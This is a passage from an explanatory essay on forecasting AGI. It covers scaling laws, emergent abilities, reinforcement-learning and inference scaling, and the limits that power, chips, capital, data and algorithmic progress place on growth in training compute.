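Gopher's size was largely wasted, because its data penalty was more than twice its size penalty. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0. Professional forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4 per cent by June 2023, more than a year later. However, Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that Gopher and Chinchilla were the only two comparable runs at that scale. All their models were also trained on each piece of text at most once,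 so the formula doesn't settle what happens when developers run short of fresh text, which matters for premise 2.

Commercial developers now often exceed the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter on purpose. Small models are cheaper to run, so the extra training can be worth the cost. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

The best public evidence that scaling trends can be extrapolated beyond the data is OpenAI's statement, quoted by the podcaster Patel (2023) in *Will scaling work?*, that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The accuracy of an extrapolation also depends on the formula used. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that combines features of the 2020 and 2022 (Chinchilla) laws. On the farthest extrapolations, its error was almost the same as the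 Chinchilla law's when both were fitted to a full grid of training runs, and about a sixth as large when both were fitted to a restricted set.

### From loss to ability

Ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss in the table by less than 3 per cent. How much this matters depends on what a model has to learn to reduce its loss by those last few hundredths.

Patel's essay is a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer makes the usual argument that predicting text well requires understanding. To predict the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene*, for example, a model needs some grasp of the gene-centred view of evolution. The Believer also argues from compression. As Greene explains, software can store a token to which the model gave probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits, so training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text.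 The Believer holds that the most compact way to store a physics textbook is to understand the physics. The Skeptic replies that compressed knowledge is a product of intelligence but is not necessarily intelligent itself, and that Plato was not an idiot for lacking modern physics.

Both positions are compatible with any fall in loss, so the dispute turned to measured abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller models lack it, and extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then their scores rose sharply. If abilities often arrive this way, premise 1 is doubtful, because "predictably" would apply to the loss but not to the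 abilities people care about. The pattern also worries people who study AI risk, because a dangerous ability could appear without warning.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that apparent jumps in ability as models grow come mostly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If a series of models gets each token right 50, 70, 90 and 99 per cent of the time, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1 per cent to 3, 35 and then 90 per cent. The score jumps even though accuracy on each token improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves. They also found that over 92 per cent of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tasks occurred under two scoring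 rules, both all-or-nothing.

All-or-nothing scoring is a good explanation of why the jumps occur, but it helps forecasters less than it first seems to, because for many purposes it is the right way to score. A bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten fails. Something similar seems to have happened with AI agents in late 2025, when programmers who had dismissed them changed their minds within about two months of the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, attributes the change to ordinary scaling and reinforcement learning, which made mistakes at each step rare enough that long chains of steps began to succeed. On this account, smooth progress led to a sudden increase in usefulness, and almost nobody predicted when it would happen.

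Researchers have become better at predicting test scores where they can first measure a quantity that changes smoothly with compute, such as a model's loss. Meta's Llama 3 team (2024) extrapolated from compute to the loss on the correct answers to a set of science questions, then used a separate curve to convert that loss into a test score. The forecast covered four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated their largest model's score. OpenAI had earlier predicted GPT-4's success on a subset of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that models of different sizes did about equally well on a test if they had the same loss. On some tests, however, every model did no better than random guessing until its loss fell below a threshold,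 even under smoother scoring rules.

Loss therefore predicts scores well on existing tests where models trained with little compute get at least some answers right. But AGI forecasters want to know about tasks that every current model fails, and for those tasks there is no trend to extrapolate.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

The question became practical in November 2026, when OpenAI proposed that developers use pretraining loss to compare their models and agree on safety limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in terms of perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of about 2.1, so the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

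Pachocki argues that training a very large predictor creates the intelligence, and that the many other techniques are "mostly *harnessing*" it. If so, loss measures intelligence directly. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki also expects "further transformative capabilities" as losses fall to between 0.68 and 0.70. This forecast gives a range of loss but doesn't specify the capabilities, which is about as precise as the evidence on emergence allows.

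Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied for the company on 4 December. He had led the 2020 scaling study with McCandlish, so he was not a skeptic of scaling laws. He published Anthropic's own loss curve but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), he also pointed out that each company measures loss on its own private code, so their numbers aren't comparable, and warned that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

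OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Anthropic's own models had been gaining about 15 points a year on that index before the spring of 2026, so the difference between GPT-4o and o1 equals roughly a year of progress at that rate.

One pair of models could be a special case. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov looked for the same effect in reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. He measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines results on many benchmarks. Among models with equal perplexity, the score rose over time at 52 per cent of the rate for the best open models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture. Ivanov doubts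 that the result necessarily carries over to the leading closed models, especially if developers responded to a cap by changing what they work on.

If the estimate is roughly right, loss accounts for about half of recent progress. Pachocki's measure is therefore worth publishing, but it leaves out too much to serve as a measure of capability. Premise 1 is also incomplete, because the other half of progress might depend on compute in some other way or might depend on it very little.

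### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

The difference between GPT-4o and o1 came from reinforcement learning. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes how OpenAI began making reasoning models in 2023 or 2024 by training a finished base model further on problems that a program could grade, along with some high-quality examples.

Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. In 2023, Patel's Believer described how a model's success rate might rise from 1% to 10% and then to 90%. The Skeptic answered that nobody had shown reinforcement learning could increase a model's underlying abilities. The Believer's forecast has held up much better. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, and notes that the change roughly coincides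 with the rise of reasoning models. But OpenAI did not release o1-preview, its first reasoning model, until September 2024, so some of the acceleration probably has another cause.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues, is the most systematic public study of whether more reinforcement learning brings predictable gains, as more pretraining does. In experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, they found that a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve as reinforcement-learning compute increases, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off at a ceiling. By fitting the curve early in a run, they could predict the later part well, in one case for a run of 100,000 processor-hours. Larger models had higher ceilings. Some changes to the method also raised the ceiling, while others only helped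 the model approach it sooner.

Reinforcement learning is also predictable, but its curve flattens within a single training run, while current models are still far from the Chinchilla law's floor on loss. Once the curve flattens, progress requires a larger base model, a better method or harder problems.

Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that the returns are poor even before the ceiling. He used charts OpenAI published with o1, which plot the model's score on a mathematics competition against compute on a logarithmic scale. Raising the score from about 20 to 80 per cent took roughly 100 times as much compute at inference. By Ord's reading, the same improvement through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much training compute.

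Such multiples were feasible while reinforcement learning used a small part of the total compute. If it uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9 per cent. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Some of the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025 may therefore have been a one-off gain from scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. The ECI trend had not slowed by July 2026, when Wiblin recorded the episode, which counts against the strongest version of this worry.

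Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and software. According to Wiblin, one of the largest open questions in forecasting AGI is how much of the improvement carries over to other work.

### Inference compute and the cost of an answer

Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting the model reason for longer or by running it many times and keeping the best result. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o3 model was tested on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles meant to resist memorisation. It scored 75.7 per cent at its lower compute setting and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute.

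Giving a model more attempts at a task helps only up to a point. Wiblin cites a rule of thumb from METR for tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where it succeeds half the time overall. The model always completes about a third of these tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. If successes can be reliably recognised, repeated attempts could raise the success rate from a half to about two thirds. Completing the last third requires a better model, or at least a better way of using it.

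Ord's main objection to all these forms of scaling is that each equal step in performance costs a multiple of the one before, so steady progress requires exponentially rising spending. Inference is the worst case because someone has to pay for it every time the model does a job, whereas developers pay for training only once. Wiblin made a similar argument in January 2026, estimating that more than half of the progress in 2025 came from letting models use more compute per question. If that continued, using an AI would eventually cost more than hiring a person, and higher scores would be little evidence of whether AI could replace anyone.

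Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this on METR's collection of software tasks, which have known completion times for skilled people. According to Wiblin, the analysis found that the cost of getting an AI to complete a task stayed at around 3 per cent of the human cost even as the tasks grew longer. Models write hundreds or thousands of times more reasoning than they did a few years ago, but mainly because people now give them bigger jobs. Suppose a professional charges $100 an hour for a 10-hour job and an AI does it for $30. If a later model does a 100-hour job for $300, the bill is ten times larger but still 3 per cent of what the professional would charge. The price of each token has also fallen. Wiblin withdrew most of the January argument as a result.

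Ord and Redwood measured different things, so both can be right. Ord's figures show what happens when a single model gets more compute. Redwood compared successive models, each of which also benefited from better training. Redwood's result shows that developers have so far improved their models fast enough for customers to avoid the steep part of Ord's curve, though the curve may still apply to each model.

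The 3 per cent figure also depends on whom METR paid to do the tasks. They were skilled people who had never seen the software, and Wiblin thinks someone who worked on it every day might in some cases finish in as little as a tenth of the time. The AI would then cost 30 per cent as much as the person. At 3 per cent, a company could let an AI reason for about 30 times longer before it cost as much as a human, but at 30 per cent only about three times longer. Wiblin thinks the thirtyfold increase could give a one-off boost, which AI companies might use to replace their own very expensive researchers.

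### The jump to Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is the clearest evidence from a released model that more pretraining still improves capabilities. By 2025 many observers believed that it no longer did, and that all progress was coming from reinforcement learning and inference. For two years, the scores of Anthropic's models on its internal capability index had risen along a nearly straight line. Mythos scored 5.8 points above that line, a jump Wiblin describes as six months of progress in three.

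Wiblin attributes this to size. Anthropic seems to have trained a much larger base model from scratch, with about five times as many parameters as the Opus models before it, according to industry rumour. The Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the training data grew in proportion, the run would need about 25 times the compute, and the reducible loss would fall by about 43 per cent. If the data stayed the same, the loss would fall by about 22 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic has not published the model's size and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law's constants to much smaller networks.

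When the jump happened, it could have been a single step up or the start of a faster trend, with AI helping to build its successors. Anthropic's own estimates varied too much to settle the question. The trend had become 1.9 times steeper if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times steeper if it began with Opus 4.6, the next model. Later releases fit a single step better. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was about one point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. Anthropic then kept improving Mythos for two months, with its staff using the model in their research, and progress returned to roughly its old rate.

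Size may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic said that it could trace the gains it had identified to research by its human staff, without significant help from AI, and that it was keeping the details secret. Better methods and a larger model probably arrived together, and outsiders can't separate their effects. The same problem applies to OpenAI's figures. Raschka takes the recent fall in its models' losses as proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau, which seems right, but Pachocki credits advances in pretraining as well as bigger runs. Premise 1 is compatible with this because effective compute includes better methods, but including them makes the premise harder to test.

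If Wiblin is right about the cause, such jumps should recur every year or two, whenever a developer has enough new chips to train its largest model yet. A forecaster who fits a trend just after a jump will get a much earlier date for AGI than one who fits it just before the next jump.

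## How long computing power and data can keep growing

Premise 2 of the argument from scaling is that effective compute will keep growing fast for years. Part of this growth comes from running more operations, which takes chips, electricity, money and, for pretraining, text. All four are finite, so growth must slow eventually. A forecast depends on when it slows and how capable AI is by then.

### Current growth rates

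Compute in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). The table compares this with growth in the resources that training depends on, and also uses figures from Epoch AI's *AI scaling* and *AI data centers*.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5 times | 5 months |
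| Cost of those runs | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times | 6 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times | 8 months |
| Compute in the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| Compute of all AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
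| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5 times | 21 months |

Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, after a 2022 Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the world's stock tripled that year. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of 1.5 million.

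The fivefold figure is less certain for recent models because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. A simple identity shows how this is possible:

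compute of a run = world's AI compute × developer's share of it × share of the developer's chips in the run × length of the run

The computing power used in a training run can grow faster than the world's supply only while at least one of the two shares, or the length of the run, is rising. The shares cannot exceed 100 per cent, and the length has a practical limit too.

Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into three immediate causes. Each year, the number of chips in a run grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of runs by a factor of 1.53 and the speed of each chip by a factor of 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

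### The length of a training run

A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date has to decide when to start training. An earlier start gives the run more time but commits it to older chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold, so a year's delay makes each dollar of computing about four times as effective. The result of a run lasting *L* years is then proportional to

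*L* × 4.05^(−*L*)

which is greatest when *L* = 1/ln 4.05, or 8.6 months. A three-month run and an 18-month run would each achieve only about 70 per cent as much. If methods improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the best length would drop to less than five months.

The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 per cent range from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, training compute would then grow by a factor of 3.6 a year instead of five. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but the other terms in the identity would then reach their own limits sooner.

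### Electric power

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) is the standard study of the physical limits to scaling. It started from the assumption that training compute would grow fourfold each year, which would lead to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. It then estimated the largest training run that each limit would allow.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
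|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in passing signals between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations was probably feasible, and that electrical power would be the first limit. Such a run would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's. To reach that size by the end of 2030, the largest run has to grow about threefold a year from July 2025, so growth could slow somewhat and the forecast could still hold.

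Power demand grows more slowly than compute. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with about 27 megawatts, and the 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors.

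The build-out has gone faster than the study assumed. Its central estimate was that the best-supplied American developer could put about 8 gigawatts into a single training run by 2030. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts for all its work at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. The largest single site had about 1.1 gigawatts in mid-2026. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 6 gigawatts in about mid-2028. Known plans imply slower growth in compute at a single site. The largest planned site, Meta's Hyperion, should hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, which implies a doubling time of 11 months from Colossus 2's present size, rather than seven.

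Money can solve much of the power problem, though not immediately. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the power supply would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips it powered. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but a new transmission line takes about ten, and the wait to connect a power station to the American grid had reached five years. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, as Google reportedly did with Gemini Ultra. Power shortages are therefore more likely to delay large runs than to prevent them.

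### Chips and memory

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that one developer could obtain at most a fifth of the supply, so the world would need about 100 million by 2030. If the world's stock triples again in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, it will reach about 60 million by the end of that year and pass 100 million in 2027.

Supply has grown this fast partly because AI has taken over factory capacity that used to serve other customers. An AI chip consists of a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, joined by advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of both this memory and this packaging, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor production. Packaging was the main bottleneck until early 2025, when memory replaced it. In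 *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix.

In 2025, AI chip designers could still get more processors made by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops for production capacity, but the capacity left to take is shrinking. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports an estimate by the analysts SemiAnalysis that by 2027 AI will use about 86 per cent of the 3-nanometre capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors. Once AI uses nearly all of a production line, the computing power produced for it each year can grow only if manufacturers build more lines or improve the chips.

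TSMC is expanding its chip production and planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* reports that capacity for its newest processes will grow 70 per cent a year. But new processes start from a small base, and the world's stock of the machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20 per cent a year, as Wiblin notes. If the total output of silicon grew at that rate and each chip kept improving by 41 per cent a year, the compute sold would multiply by about 1.7 each year, compared with 2.5 now. Even 1.7 may be too high, because some past improvement came from using more silicon per chip.

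### Capital

Wall Street's forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Epoch AI, using a broader measure, estimates that spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1 per cent of world output. The large cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, while the cash from their operations has grown by 23 per cent. Their spending overtook that cash in the second quarter of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), so they have to fund further growth through borrowing, new investors or savings elsewhere.

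The companies can do this for a while, because they remain very profitable and demand for chips is strong. The price of renting a given amount of compute has usually fallen by about 30 per cent a year, but by July 2026 the rent for an H100 had risen by half since December, even though much better chips were on sale. Wiblin estimates that the data centres built in 2026 need to earn about $600 billion a year to repay their investors, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for combined annual revenue of over $200 billion by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion as a test case and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate constraint.

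Money will limit the growth of computing power if that growth continues long enough. Suppose capital spending is $1 trillion in 2027 and performance per dollar keeps improving 1.5 times a year. For the world's computing power to grow fourfold a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7 times a year. It would pass $7 trillion in 2029 and reach about $19 trillion in 2030, more than a sixth of current world output. If spending instead kept growing at today's 70 per cent a year, it would reach about $5 trillion in 2030. Investors would pay for fourfold growth only if AI were already increasing economic growth dramatically.

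Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between the decision to invest and the finished model. Buying existing chips takes six months, building a data centre one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Investors want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so on this estimate a trillion-dollar cluster would slip from about 2030 to 2035. There is little sign of the slowdown so far. The essay put the growth of OpenAI's compute at 2.2 times a year, and the company's spending has since grown faster. But no single developer has yet invested at the scale where the longest delays, those for new factories, apply.

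### Why the years to about 2030 are unusual

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 per cent in five. After that, their compute can grow no faster than the world's supply. Todd adds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a jump in training compute, like the one that may be behind Claude Mythos, makes later progress arrive early and can't be sustained.

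Growth is therefore likely to reach several limits at about the same time: the length of training runs, AI's share of advanced chip production, the leading developers' share of AI chips, and the amount investors will spend before they see returns. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Measured on a logarithmic scale, that slowdown would reduce annual growth from a factor of 5 to a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, which agrees with the estimate above from chip factories. At that rate, progress that took six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

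The chance of AGI in each year depends on how fast compute grows. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know how much compute AGI needs, and gives each further tenfold increase a 15 per cent chance of being enough if the earlier ones were not. If compute grows fivefold a year, the chance of AGI is about 11 per cent a year, or 37 per cent over four years. If compute then slows to growing 1.6-fold a year and AGI has not arrived, the chance falls to about 3 per cent a year and takes about 14 years to add up to 37 per cent. This is why forecasters who rely on scaling can think AGI is unusually likely before about 2030 and still think it could be decades away if it has not arrived by then.

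Growth could slow without stopping. Epoch AI stresses that the world's stock of compute can grow for years even if spending stays flat, and better methods would continue to raise effective compute. The limits could also change. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment, regulation, supply bottlenecks and the automation of research as the most credible reasons for a break from the trend, and the last of these could speed growth up.

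### When the text runs out

Pretraining also needs text, which people write much more slowly than companies build data centres. At the Chinchilla law's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter (*N* = *D*/20), the 6*ND* rule for compute becomes

*C* ≈ 0.3 × *D*²

A hundredfold increase in compute therefore calls for ten times as much text.

| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Text for a balanced run (trillion tokens) |
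|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 18 |
| 5 × 10²⁶, the size of Grok 4's run | 41 |
| 2 × 10²⁹, Epoch AI's figure for 2030 | 820 |
| 10³⁵ | 580,000 |

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repeated use. It projected that developers would use a dataset of that size between 2026 and 2032, or somewhat earlier if they trained small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. In its study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI used an unadjusted figure of 500 trillion tokens for the indexed web, enough for a balanced training run of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and expected developers to reach that limit in about 2029.

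The Skeptic in Patel's debate described a far worse shortage. The character extrapolated from scaling curves that an AI would need 10³⁵ FLOP to write a scientific paper indistinguishable from a person's, and concluded that developers had 100,000 times too little data. Reusing text and adding images might multiply the supply a few times, but not 100,000 times. Patel took the worry seriously enough to give a 30 per cent chance that language models and their close relatives would fail to lead to AGI, and a 70 per cent chance of AGI by 2040.

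The size of the shortage depends on what counts as usable text. A run of 10³⁵ FLOP needs 580,000 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times a high-quality collection of six trillion but only 1,200 times the indexed web. The figure of 10³⁵ is the weaker part of the argument. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, running at full speed for a year, could perform only about 10³⁰ operations, so the model must have used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that the Skeptic thought necessary. The extrapolation covered only pretraining and left out reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

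### Ways around the shortage

The simplest remedy for a shortage of text is to train on the same text again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes over a dataset worked almost as well as fresh text, but that by about 40 passes further repetition no longer helped. Four passes make the dataset effectively four times larger, which supports 16 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, it will use up that gain in less than two years. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Konwoo Kim and colleagues, 2025) did better by combining several models and penalising large parameter values more heavily, which matched its baseline with about a fifth of the data. The experiments used only 200 million tokens, so the gain at commercial scale is uncertain.

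Epoch AI estimated that the internet also holds about ten trillion images and ten trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens for each image or second, they would add about 400 trillion tokens, nearly doubling the supply. Developers already train models on these media so that the models can process pictures and speech, but Epoch AI found little research on whether training on video makes a model better at law or mathematics.

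Developers can also have models write new training data. This works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one, because a program can discard the wrong answers. Epoch AI calculated that generating such data might roughly double the cost of a training run, since a model that reasons for ten times longer can produce text as good as that of a model trained with ten times the compute. Microsoft's Phi-4 (2024), whose training mixture was about 40 per cent synthetic, beat its teacher model, GPT-4o, on science and mathematics questions, which is some evidence that the method does more than copy the teacher. Rewording existing text also helps. In an experiment for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025), a model trained once on each of ten rewordings of a dataset answered 29 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, against 24 per cent for a model trained ten times on the original.

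The main objection to synthetic data is model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of models is trained on the previous generation's output, the models gradually lose the rarer features of the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that year that the damage stayed limited if developers added synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it. Commercial developers can do this, so collapse is more a reason for care than a barrier. A harder problem is that rewording a text adds no facts to it, and for most subjects no program can check whether a model's new claims are true.

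Reinforcement learning has done the most to reduce dependence on human text. It needs environments, which are tasks with a way to grade the result, and models can help build them. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model (2025) describes over 1,800 synthetic environments and 85,000 prompts. The training that followed pretraining cost more than a tenth as much as pretraining itself. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without this training. *Slowdown After 2028* raises the possibility that such training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, in which case a shortage of text would eventually limit reinforcement learning too.

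Together, these methods make it unlikely that a shortage of text will stop progress before limits on chips and money slow it. They work better in some subjects than in others. Developers can generate almost unlimited practice in programming and mathematics, but they have no comparable source of practice in managing a team or judging a legal strategy, where results take months and people disagree about what counts as success.

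## Algorithmic progress and effective compute

The supply of chips, power and money limits the physical part of effective compute. The other part is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reach the same performance with less computation. If last year's methods needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some test score and this year's need a quarter of that, algorithms have improved fourfold. Researchers can in principle count chips, but they have to infer algorithmic progress by comparing models that differ in size, data and method at once.

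### Estimates from past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the estimate with which later researchers compare theirs. They assembled 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, training data and losses on standard texts. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which each parameter and each token becomes more valuable as time passes:

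*N*(effective) = *N* × e^(*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

*D*(effective) = *D* × e^(*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

*Y* is a model's publication date, *Y*₀ is a reference year, and *a* and *b* are the rates of improvement. If a 2020 model predicts text better than a 2015 model with the same *N* and *D*, the difference counts as algorithmic progress in the formula. Since training compute is about 6*ND*, better algorithms alone increase effective compute at the combined rate *a* + *b*. In the preferred version, this doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, or increased it about 2.7-fold a year. The 95 per cent interval for the doubling time was about 5 to 14 months, equivalent to between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. Growth in physical compute contributed even more to performance over the period than better algorithms did.

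The estimate relies on pretraining loss, so it misses any improvement between models with the same loss. Ivanov found that such improvement accounts for roughly half of recent progress in open models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score that combines results on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

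where *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they looked at families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, so that only compute varied. They then calculated *b* for each leading model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. With an average *k* of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

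The average hides a lot of disagreement, because only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta.

| Family used to find *k* | *k* | Yearly gain from methods | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

A low *k* means that compute does little, so the formula attributes whatever improvement remains to algorithms. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 came out so differently and are suspicious of it, but had no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the yearly gain would be four- or fivefold. The sixfold figure is therefore a central estimate from a range of no progress to fiftyfold.

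### Four years of compounding

If physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or about 20,000-fold (12⁴) in four years. If algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, it grows about 1,300-fold (6⁴). The next table adds two other rates. It also shows how long a 20,000-fold increase would take if physical compute grew fourfold a year or only 1.6-fold, roughly the pace that chip factories and investors might sustain after 2030.

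| Yearly gain from methods | Effective compute after 4 years, compute growing 4-fold | Years to 20,000-fold, compute growing 4-fold | Years to 20,000-fold, compute growing 1.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 times | 7.1 | 21.1 |
| 1.5 times | 1,300 times | 5.5 | 11.3 |
| 3 times | 20,000 times | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 330,000 times | 3.1 | 4.4 |

While physical compute is growing fast, the difference between a 1,300-fold and a 20,000-fold increase in effective compute amounts to a delay of a year and a half. If each tenfold increase again has a 15 per cent chance of being enough for AGI, the chance of AGI within four years is 50 per cent with the faster algorithms and 40 per cent with the slower ones. Once physical compute slows, the same disagreement about algorithms makes a difference of five years. Forecasters who expect AGI after 2030 therefore need a more precise estimate of algorithmic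 progress than those who expect it sooner.

### Which factor has done more

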